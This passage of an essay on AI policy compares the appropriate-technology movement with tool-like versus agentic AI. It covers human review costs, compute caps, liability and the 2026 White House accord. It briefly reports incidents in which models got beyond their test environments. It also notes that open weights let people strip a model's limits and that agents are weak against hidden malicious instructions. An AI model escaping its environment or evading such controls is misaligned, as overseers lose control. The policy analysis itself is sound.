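Polak's point about price can't explain what happened to improved cooking stoves, because many households got them for almost nothing. *Up in Smoke* (Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone, 2016) followed one such programme in Orissa, a poor state in eastern India, where the charity Gram Vikas was building mud stoves that enclosed the flame and carried the smoke up a chimney. Each stove cost about $12.50, and the charity paid nearly all of it. In laboratory tests the stoves produced less indoor smoke and used less fuel than traditional ones.

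A public lottery in each village decided the order in which 2,600 households would get a stove. A third got theirs at the start, another third about two years later, and the rest at the end. Because the order was random, any later difference between the groups was probably due to the stoves. The researchers followed the households for four years, much longer than earlier trials.

In the early years, households that had won a stove cooked only 3.5 more meals a week on a good improved stove than households still waiting for one. That was about a quarter of their meals, and they went on using their old stoves too. By the third year the difference had fallen to 1.8 meals, because people did not clean the chimneys or keep up with other maintenance.

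The health results followed from this. In the first year, the main cooks had 7.5% less carbon monoxide in their breath, but the children had no significant reduction. After that, the researchers detected no effect on the cooks either. They found no improvement in lung function, coughs, blood pressure or babies' birth weight. The households burned as much wood as before and spent more time on repairs, but they told the researchers they were satisfied with the stoves.

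This is strong evidence about a cheap stove under ordinary conditions, and Gram Vikas was better at running such programmes than most charities. But it doesn't show that every stove would fail. A trial in Guatemala used stoves that cost $100 to $150, and fieldworkers inspected them weekly and arranged repairs. Hanna and colleagues regard results from that kind of trial as an upper limit on what a stove can do without regular inspections.

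An office that buys a careful AI adviser should measure what share of its work goes through the adviser, and measure it again after two years. Counting accounts could mislead the office, as counting stoves could mislead a stove programme, because staff may say they like the adviser but open it only twice a week and give everything else to an agent on their phones. Some of the best safeguards are small daily chores, such as a nurse entering the dose she has worked out before seeing the system's. Like sweeping a chimney, these chores take effort now to prevent a harm that may never be visible.

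### When no wage is low enough

Some tools are bad choices even for people who have the money and are willing to do the chores. The economist Richard Eckaus argued in 1955 that there are only a few efficient ways to make a product at any one time. Kaplinsky credits Eckaus, Arghiri Emmanuel and others with the objection that labour-intensive methods may have fallen so far behind other methods that they need more of both labour and capital. A poor country that chooses such a method gives up output and gets nothing in return.

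It may seem odd that a simple method could need more capital. But a slow loom occupies a shed and ties up a stock of yarn for longer, and the cost is spread over less cloth. Suppose there are three ways to weave 100 metres:

| | Capital cost | Labour | Total at no wage | Total at $1 a day | Total at $3 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good hand loom** | $10 | 20 days | $10 | $30 | $70 |
| **Outdated hand loom** | $50 | 20 days | $50 | $70 | $110 |
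| **Power loom** | $40 | 2 days | $40 | $42 | $46 |

The good hand loom is cheaper than the power loom when wages are below about $1.67 a day, but the outdated hand loom is never cheaper, even if the weavers work for nothing.

Whether a real technology resembles the good loom or the outdated one is a question of fact. India's open-pan sugar plants needed less capital than the vacuum mills, which was at least one advantage that could make them profitable when wages were low. But Eckaus and Emmanuel were right about the danger, and it applies to advice-only AI. If companies spend nearly all their research money on agents, an adviser could end up taking more of the user's time than an agent and giving worse answers. It would then not be worth using, however little the reviewer was paid.

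By the same reasoning, research could bring a neglected method back. In 2009 Kaplinsky thought this had begun to happen in China and India, driven by profit. He thought Schumacher had the right idea but lacked entrepreneurs in poor countries, engineers there who could develop new products, and customers with money. By 2000, developing countries carried out about a fifth of the world's research and development, compared with about 2% around 1970, although the two figures don't cover quite the same countries. Hundreds of millions of households had also come to earn just enough for businesses to profit from selling to them.

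Firms that design for such customers face low wages, unreliable electricity and buyers who will accept lower quality for a lower price. Their products therefore tend to be cheap and robust. An Indian company was introducing a basic car at about $2,000, when the cheapest cars in rich countries cost more than $15,000. A South African trader told Kaplinsky that he could buy three Chinese cardboard-packaging machines for the price of one European machine, and that the Chinese ones coped better with African conditions. A Ugandan industrialist reported that all of the country's new small rice mills, more than 400, had come from China.

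Kaplinsky calls much of this conjecture, and a few conversations with businessmen can't establish a worldwide trend. He also noticed that poor customers were less concerned about pollution or working conditions in the factory, so the new products met Schumacher's economic requirements better than his social and environmental ones. Companies will probably make cheap, simple AI advisers too if enough people want to buy them. They have less reason to make advisers that are easy to stop using or that keep users in practice, because few customers ask about either before they buy.

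### The case for agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks the market will favour agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he gives one argument about economics and one about intelligence.

The economic argument is that people use advice as a substitute for the result they want, so they will drop it when a machine can deliver that result directly. A driver who asks for directions wants to arrive, and would rather not drive at all. An investor wants money, and even excellent advice about a share price is of little use when the price will change within microseconds.

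This argument gets stronger as AI gets faster. If an AI system takes 50 minutes to prepare a contract and a lawyer takes 10 minutes to check it, dropping the check makes the job 1.2 times as fast, which hardly seems worth the risk. If a later system needs only 5 minutes, dropping the same check makes the job three times as fast. If it needs 30 seconds, the check takes up nearly all the time, and dropping it makes the job 21 times as fast.

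The human may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Branwen, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings in advance.

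The second argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as quicker. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next, how long to think and when to look something up. Branwen also argues that an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always decline to act and just give advice. It should therefore perform at least as well as the tool, provided it has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

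The proof is valid for performance but leaves out trust. A user who wants only advice must trust an agent not to act, but doesn't need to trust a tool in that way. The argument about learning also counts many steps inside the system as "actions", such as deciding which words in a question deserve most attention. Karnofsky's tool could take all of those steps and still leave the decision to its user. Searching the web or running an experiment reaches outside the system, and a ban on those actions would put the tool at a real disadvantage.

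Speed also sometimes matters little. If a client won't sign a contract until next Tuesday, waiting ten minutes for a lawyer does no harm. Farmers in Ethiopia mostly rejected a steel plough that had halved cultivation time in trials, because it was more expensive and heavier than their wooden one, wore out sooner and was hard to repair in the village. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents, but expects that "the pressure will always be there".

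### What people chose in 2025 and 2026

Programming fits this prediction best. The software company that He and colleagues studied had turned over most of its coding, and much of its review, to AI. Anthropic's figure for how much of its research Claude leads also supports the prediction. Code suits agents because a computer can test it by running it, and a programmer can usually undo a bad change.

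Demand for advice was still very large among the general public. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified messages from ordinary users. About 49% asked for information or advice, and this share was growing faster than the 40% that asked ChatGPT to produce something, most often a piece of writing. But ChatGPT could do little on a user's behalf during most of the study period, so these figures can't show how many people would have preferred an agent. Even when users asked ChatGPT to produce something, they mostly still had to decide what to do with the result.

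In its September 2025 Economic Index report, Anthropic found that the share of Claude conversations in which people delegated a whole task, with little discussion, had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Among businesses that had built Claude into their own software, 77% of use followed automation patterns. Most of these businesses have programmers, who may have been automating things already.

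Workers' stated wishes were mixed. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks from their own occupations. The workers favoured automation for 46% of the tasks, often because it would free their time for more valuable work. In 45% of the occupations, they most often wanted an equal partnership between person and machine. Surveys like this deserve some caution because people may not use what they say they like, as with the stoves in Orissa. The employer will also often make the choice instead of the worker.

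These findings support Branwen on routine work that has a clear result, but they give weaker support to the claim that advice is always a substitute for something else. A woman who asks whether to leave her job, or what her diagnosis means, wants to understand her situation and make up her own mind, and an agent that acted for her would not give her that.

### Two replies

In the ninth chapter of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre argues that humanity "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping short of systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. People have barely begun to use the AI they already have. Many of the most impressive systems, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are narrow. Physicists can already do physics research, and better tools would help them a great deal. Aguirre concedes that cures for some diseases would come later,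 and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks it is safer to err on the side of waiting, because people can still build the more powerful systems once they know how to control them, but can't undo a catastrophe.

This is a good argument about what humanity as a whole should want. It is less convincing for places that are short of experts, since a clinic with no doctor has nobody to use a tool made for doctors. It also doesn't show that any particular company will choose the tool. A firm that gives up an agent loses customers to a rival that keeps one, even if the world would lose little if both gave them up. Aguirre seems to see this difficulty, since he proposes legal limits on such systems and doesn't rely on buyers' restraint.

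Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer to the argument about intelligence. They argue that the constraints that make the Scientist AI's predictions accurate also make coordinated deception difficult, so developers would not have to give up accuracy to get safety. They acknowledge that its ability to compete with other systems' predictions depends on separate assumptions, including that training gets close enough to the ideal probabilities. Customers who need something done could use an agent built from ordinary software around the predictor, and the predictor would check each action for risk.

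That last step is probably realistic in giving up the idea that people will settle for advice. The drawbacks are harder to judge. Their method does without the training on results that has made other developers' agents good at finishing tasks. On hard questions, it also averages over several lines of reasoning, which takes extra computing. If the Scientist AI turned out to need more computing and human attention than an ordinary agent without being more accurate, it would be in the position of the outdated hand loom.

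### When checking pays

A buyer can work out roughly when reviewed advice is worth its cost. Suppose an agent and an adviser run on the same model and cost the same, so that the only difference is a person who checks the adviser's proposals before anything happens. Checking costs the reviewer's wage multiplied by the time it takes. It saves the loss from one error multiplied by the fall in the probability of an error. Reviewed advice is therefore cheaper when

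wage × checking time < fall in error probability × loss per error.

At $60 an hour, a ten-minute check costs $10. If it reduces the chance of an error from 3% to 1%, it is worthwhile only when an error would lose more than $10 ÷ 0.02 = $500. Checking would make sense to prevent a wrong bank transfer of $5,000, but not a harmless misspelling of a name in an email.

| | Cost of a check | Fall in error probability | Loss per error must exceed |
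|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer at $60 an hour** | $10 | 2 points | $500 |
| **Same reviewer, much better AI** | $10 | 0.2 points | $5,000 |
| **Reviewer at $5 an hour** | $0.83 | 2 points | $42 |
| **Reviewer who catches no more errors than she adds** | $10 | None | No loss is large enough |

The second row shows why better AI tends to push people out of the work. If a system makes a tenth as many mistakes, the reviewer has a tenth as many to catch but costs the same. People may trust the better system with larger decisions, though, and the higher cost of each error could offset this effect. In the third row, low wages favour the more labour-intensive method, as Schumacher would have expected, provided that someone qualified is available at that wage. In the last row, the person mainly adds errors, like the chess player who clicks on the wrong square.

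The most uncertain number is the fall in error probability, because it depends on how well people check. A company can estimate it by planting mistakes for reviewers to find, but it should do this on a normal working day. Testing a careful reviewer in a quiet room would be as misleading as testing a toolcarrier on a research station. If a delay is expensive, its cost belongs with the wages on the left-hand side.

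A buyer can choose to check only the riskiest proposals. Suppose that ten of every hundred proposals have a 15% chance of being wrong and the other ninety have a 0.5% chance. Each check costs $10 and catches two-thirds of errors, and each error loses $400. Checking all hundred then costs $1,000 and saves about $520, while checking only the ten risky ones costs $100 and saves $400. This works only if somebody can tell which ten are risky. Reliable probabilities, which the Scientist AI's designers hope to supply, could therefore make human review affordable where buyers would otherwise drop it.

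The rule also assumes that the person choosing bears the whole loss, which is often untrue. For example, a company's agent might handle insurance claims and make mistakes that cost $2,000 each, with the company paying $300 and the customer the rest. A $10 check on each claim that prevents two mistakes per hundred claims saves an average of $40 per claim, but only $6 of that goes to the company. The company will drop the check unless liability law or the prospect of losing customers makes it count the other $34.

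The bias can also be toward too much checking. An employee who might lose her job over a $100 mistake has good reason to check everything, whatever it costs her employer. Some offices may keep a person in charge for that reason long after checking starts to cost more than the mistakes it prevents.

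## Enforcement: whether the limits will hold

Liability law could make a company keep checks it would otherwise drop, but only if legislators pass the law and courts apply it. The appropriate technology movement put little effort into that kind of politics, and several of its more sympathetic critics thought this was its main mistake.

### Better tools, same owners

David Dickson, a British science journalist, made the argument early, in *Alternative Technology and the Politics of Technical Change* (1974). He thought industrial technology had taken its form partly because it helped owners and managers control workers. He liked small-scale tools but thought they could come into wide use only as part of a struggle over who held power. A factory owner who wants to set the pace of work has no reason to install a machine that lets the workers set it, however well the machine runs.

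Langdon Winner criticised the American movement on similar grounds in *Building the Better Mousetrap*, a chapter of his 1986 book *The Whale and the Reactor*. Winner thought many of the movement's members had applied to solar collectors and windmills the proverb that the world will beat a path to the door of anyone who builds a better mousetrap. They expected households to adopt these devices one by one, and society to change without a fight. They had no real plan for dealing with the companies that owned the power stations.

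In *The Rise and Fall of the Appropriate Technology Movement in the United States* (1993), the historian Carroll Pursell described how the movement lost its public support. It promoted self-reliance but depended heavily on public money. The Reagan administration cut solar research and in 1981 closed the agency that funded the National Center for Appropriate Technology. California's next governor abolished the state's Office of Appropriate Technology, and Congress let the tax credit for household solar equipment expire at the end of 1985. Pursell blamed industries that profited from large-scale technology and a culture that admired big, aggressive machines as manly and thought the alternatives soft. His explanation fits solar heating better than the wheeled toolcarrier, which farmers rejected without pressure from industry.

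"I have no hope in politicians," Schumacher said in the 1970s, as quoted by Willoughby. He reasoned that politicians carry out the wishes of the majority, and that the necessary change would never come from the majority. He compared elections to replacing a ship's crew with another that does exactly the same, and thought no government could do much until the technology changed.

Willoughby replied to the political critics that choosing a technology is itself a form of politics. He defined politics broadly, as any use of power to maintain or reform people's surroundings, so villagers who build their own turbine already practice it. He complained that political theorists treated technology as passive material that any new government could redirect. He also quoted a different essay, in which Winner argued that a device incompatible with the society people would choose "ought to be excluded from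 society altogether".

This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks engineers should wait for a revolution, but a weaker one to *Building the Better Mousetrap*. Excluding a device takes a law, inspectors and enough votes, and a broad definition of politics provides none of them. Willoughby himself admitted that refuting the theoretical objections didn't guarantee that the movement's tools would spread.

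Illich wanted people to agree politically on upper limits for their tools. He thought that once an enterprise had passed its second watershed, it hardly mattered whether individuals, companies or the state owned it. He thought, for example, that transport becomes compulsory once traffic moves above a certain speed.

Such a ceiling has to be a public rule that applies to everyone, like a speed limit. A driver who keeps to 15 miles an hour while everyone else does 50 will be late for work, and the road will be no safer for cyclists.

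*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, published by Schneier on Security in August 2026, updates Dickson's argument. It argues that gaps in old political and economic systems are the main influence on how people develop and use AI. Large developers have worked hard to let their models use email and the web reliably, which makes the models easier to sell. They do not seem to have given the same priority to reducing flattery, and a model that disagrees with its users may not be easier to sell.

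### When safety depends on the neighbours

A village handpump usually doesn't need the neighbours' cooperation to work, and neither did a stove or a brick oven. Parts of Bangladesh are an exception, because motor pumps for irrigation have lowered the water table so far that shallow handpumps ran dry in the dry season.

Tool AI needs enforcement for one of its purposes, which is to protect people from agents that others release. A clinic that chooses an AI adviser over an AI agent keeps its staff in charge and protects its records from its own software, whatever anyone else does. But that choice doesn't protect it from another organisation's agent, which might break into the clinic's network or help someone make a weapon.

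Suppose ten companies build agents, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster that affects everyone. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If one company switches to tools, the chance falls to 8.6%. That company gives up its agents to reduce the risk by about one percentage point, and everyone else, including its competitors, benefits equally from the reduction.

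If nine of the ten companies switch, the risk falls to 1%, so an incomplete agreement could still be very valuable. But the tenth company would probably gain the others' customers. If the risk depends on how much people use agents rather than how many companies make them, most of the benefit could disappear.

In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre distinguishes developments that governments should prohibit from those they should manage. A prohibition usually has to be international, because developers can avoid a local one by moving. Its definitions also need to be as crisp as possible. Countries can manage less dangerous systems separately, with institutions that can handle grey areas. Like Schumacher, he thinks people can't rely on nature to set the limit, since AI's scientific problems have proved easier than researchers expected.

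### The freedom to alter

The movement wanted people to be able to alter their tools. Villagers could mend the Bush Pump with improvised parts, and Illich resented cars that their owners couldn't fix. With AI, this freedom conflicts with limiting what a system can do. Someone who has a model's parameters can retrain it to correct its mistakes, but also to remove its limits. A user can also put a model in a scaffold that acts on its answers. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to allow repairs without also letting people remove or bypass the limits.

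*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), a report from a November 2024 meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners in San Francisco, argues that open models let outsiders look for faults, people in many places fix them, and different cultures have a say in what counts as harm. Developers who run their own copy also control the safety software around it and don't face unexpected updates.

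One comparison comes from the American government's cybersecurity agency. Security specialists have argued for decades about publishing tools that help both attackers and defenders, and most now think publication does more good than harm, partly because many attackers would get the tools anyway. The comparison works well for software faults, which a company can often patch within days. It works less well for biological weapons, because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities that quickly.

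François and colleagues also treat safety as a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model. A mediocre model behind a good filter may be safer than an excellent one with access to a bank account. This is useful advice for a clinic, but it offers little protection against a person who intends harm, who will leave out the filter. The report acknowledges other gaps, including agents' weak defences against malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Most hosted models come with some filters, but people who use open models have to find and install their own.

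Aguirre argues against releasing powerful models in this way. In the ninth chapter of Keep the Future Human, he writes that anyone who can modify such a model can probably remove its safety measures. He wants strong restrictions on what developers may release, similar to those on the details of nuclear technology and explosives. He also doubts that open models would do much to spread power, because Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. However, the free system Linux runs most of the world's web servers, so the example only partly supports his point.

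His own remedies for concentrated power include AI that governments develop under democratic oversight, non-profit developers modeled on Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and public funds that own shares in AI companies. These could spread the benefits of AI without giving everyone the parameters. A clinic still could not repair its own model, though a public developer might be more willing than a private one to repair it for the clinic.

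Aguirre's case is strong for the most capable models, because a supplier can withdraw a model it hosts, while nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The case is much weaker for models that fit on a laptop, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which took very roughly 10²⁴ operations to train. Aguirre's own plan would not require developers to report a model until its training reached 10²⁵ operations, and it sets the cap at 10²⁷.

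His accounting rules complicate this. Many small models learn from the answers of larger ones, and Aguirre would add the larger model's training to the smaller one's total. This closes a loophole, but a model small enough to run on a laptop could then exceed the cap because of the larger model's training. An inspector couldn't tell this from the model file alone, so the developer would need records from the original training, ideally with cryptographic proof that they are genuine.

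The conflict also affects what counts as a tool in law. Aguirre would treat a system as "passive" only if it has very little ability to act without direct human involvement, "even under modest modification". The condition about modification would prevent a company from selling an agent as a tool and letting customers add the last few lines of code. But hardly any capable general model would meet it, because programmers routinely turn such models into agents. The supplier of a hosted model might argue that its own software blocks this, but the publisher of an open-weight model could not, and would have to show that the model was small, weak or narrow.

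### Who has to agree

Somebody would have to enforce caps and liability rules. Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, which Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote in 2025 after interviewing experts, describes two possible futures instead. In the Tool AI scenario, people build advanced, controllable systems that are often narrow and don't replace human judgement. The other scenario, d/acc (decentralised, democratic, defensive and differential acceleration), relies on many local projects that make society harder to attack.

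| | Who must act | What happens if one party refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute caps** | The United States and China, then other countries and a few chip companies | Members restrict its supply of chips, and the United States may lift its own pause |
| **Liability** | Legislators and courts | A local developer pays for the harm anyway, but a foreign one may escape |
| **Tool AI scenario** | Developers, with support from governments and funders | One company's agents can undo the restraint of the others |
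| **d/acc scenario** | Towns, companies and volunteers, each for themselves | The others keep their defences, but that party stays exposed |

Aguirre proposes introducing the caps in stages. The American government would first ask companies to stop any training run above 10²⁷ operations, and would tell other governments that it might lift this pause if they didn't follow. Within about a year, developers would have to register runs above 10²⁵ operations, and large groups of chips would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep working. The countries that can make advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members could get technical help, and countries that stayed out would face export controls.

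Most countries can't make advanced chips, so export controls would give them a good reason to join a treaty. But China has its own chip industry, and the treaty can't work without China. If China refused to join, the main threat would be that America would start racing again. That might persuade the Chinese government if it fears the race, but not if it expects to win. America's November 2026 rule on rented chips shows that Washington can restrict other countries' computing quickly. But that rule restricts a rival, and a treaty would also require Washington to restrict American companies.

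Liability rules need fewer countries to agree, because one country can start by itself. Under fault-based law, a victim usually has to show that a company was careless. Aguirre would apply strict liability to systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, so the developer would pay for any harm however careful it was. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the whole amount from any one of the companies responsible. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence and could face criminal charges in the worst cases. Ordinary fault-based liability would still apply to systems that are small, weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe.

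If its agent fell under the strict rules, the insurance company that paid only $300 of each $2,000 mistake would then have to count the whole loss, so the $10 check would be worth keeping. Developers would also become warier of customers who modify their models, since they might have to pay for any resulting harm. A strict law could therefore discourage open-weight releases even if it didn't mention them.

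Liability is less effective against the largest harms. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $10 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $100 million to prevent the disaster. The threat of prison might help, but Aguirre concedes that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale risks to the public. He wants it mainly because legislators could clarify it quickly while slower regulation is being developed. He would also let judges order a company to stop a dangerous project.

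Insurers could in principle make liability work better for ordinary harms by charging less to companies that take good precautions. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that insurers are instead pulling back from AI. A company without insurance still has reason to be careful, but it has no insurer to check its precautions and set a premium based on them.

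Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes the opposite approach, which is to offer companies immunity if they accept outside audits and disclose their practices. Companies might then reveal more about how their agents fail, because they would have less to fear from admitting it. But victims could lose their right to compensation. Aguirre's exemptions are less generous, since victims could still sue a careless company.

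Foresight's Tool AI scenario depends on developers choosing to scale up tools instead of agents. Because tools can displace workers too, it also includes national and regional funds that own shares in AI infrastructure and robots and pay dividends to citizens. The scenario is meant to help people imagine a future, so it would be unfair to judge it as an enforcement plan. But the asymmetry still applies fully, because a company that kept building agents could gain customers while all the others held back.

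In a discussion of the project on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worry about AI, one of the authors told a reader that the experts had mostly seen tool AI as an interim solution, which would leave people free to build more powerful systems later. The reader had surveyed the forum's users, and only one of 39 had voted for banning agents, though the reader noted that the question implied a permanent ban. A temporary limit is probably easier to agree on, but somebody has to decide when it ends, and the companies that want to build agents can always argue that the time has come.

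The d/acc scenario is closer to the appropriate technology movement in both spirit and personnel. Foresight Institute lists Marcin Jakubowski among its contributors, and his Open Source Ecology publishes designs for farm and workshop machines that people can build themselves. In one example, a town's solar panels and batteries earn money by serving the main grid but can run on their own when it fails. Such a system protects the town whether or not other towns have one, so the asymmetry applies only partly to d/acc.

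Decentralised defence has the movement's weaknesses too. The same discussion quotes a passage in which rich communities can afford several days of backup power while poorer ones remain vulnerable, and the reader objected that batteries were still far too expensive to store days' worth of electricity. Decentralised defence also assumes that defenders can keep up with attackers, which seems more likely for power cuts and ordinary hacking than for a new disease or an AI system much more capable than anything the defenders have.

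The two scenarios could complement each other, and Erkers discussed combining them in Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). One sensible division would be international caps on the few largest systems and freedom to alter and share smaller ones, while towns and companies build up their defences. Aguirre has also broadened his proposals. In the May 2026 Future of Life Institute podcast *Why we should build AI tools, not AI replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*, he argues for tools built for particular purposes, along with limits on access, guardrails outside the model, liability and international cooperation.

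### The rules in December 2026

American policy has moved away from binding limits. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to share safety test results with the government, according to CGTN (2026), and President Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office. Aguirre notes that the order also required developers to register models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a weaker version of the first step in his plan.

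On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor who also checks them, and an independent board committee that oversees everyone involved.

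The accord had no dates until the companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to the deadlines listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

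All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, Mascellino reports, although its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. A company that missed a deadline would embarrass itself but break no new regulation. François and colleagues observe, however, that where regulation is unsettled, reputational risk is often a key reason companies adopt safety measures. The accord does not apply to companies that didn't sign, such as Microsoft, whose draft code puts human control first, or Moonshot in Beijing.

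The accord comes nearest to limiting autonomy in its provisions on hacking. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will introduce controls to ensure that models do not access digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways". This is reasonable, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments. But the controls restrict only access that nobody intended. An agent that runs a company's accounts for a month without consulting anyone would comply, as long as its owner had given it access.

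Other American rules may make limits harder to impose. Fortune's opinion article *Something big is happening in AI* (2026) praises Montana for passing a "Right to Compute" law, which restricts interference with residents' use of AI. The National Center for Appropriate Technology opened in the same state fifty years earlier, and its founders might have liked protecting people's freedom to use their own tools. A law like this could protect the clinic with a laptop, but a company with a very large data centre might also try to use it against a compute cap.

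Companies and their backers are spending heavily on the politics that Schumacher gave up on. Helena's *Charting a third way for AI* reports that Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports candidates opposed to AI regulation, has raised more than $100 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, donated to it and also signed the accord. Donating and signing are consistent if he prefers voluntary commitments to laws, but the money will make it harder to turn those commitments into law.

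The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which LawAI describes as the first comprehensive legal framework designed specifically to govern AI. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers may exceed this threshold, but they then have extra duties, such as testing the model. For high-risk uses, the Act requires systems that people can oversee and interrupt, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone those requirements.

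None of these measures limits how much an AI system may do by itself. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation comes closer for some decisions. Since 2018, it has given people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions with serious effects that a computer makes alone, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. A bank can't comply by having an employee click "approve" on everything, because under regulators' guidance the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But the rule only protects people from decisions about themselves, so it would not stop an AI agent from breaking into a computer network.
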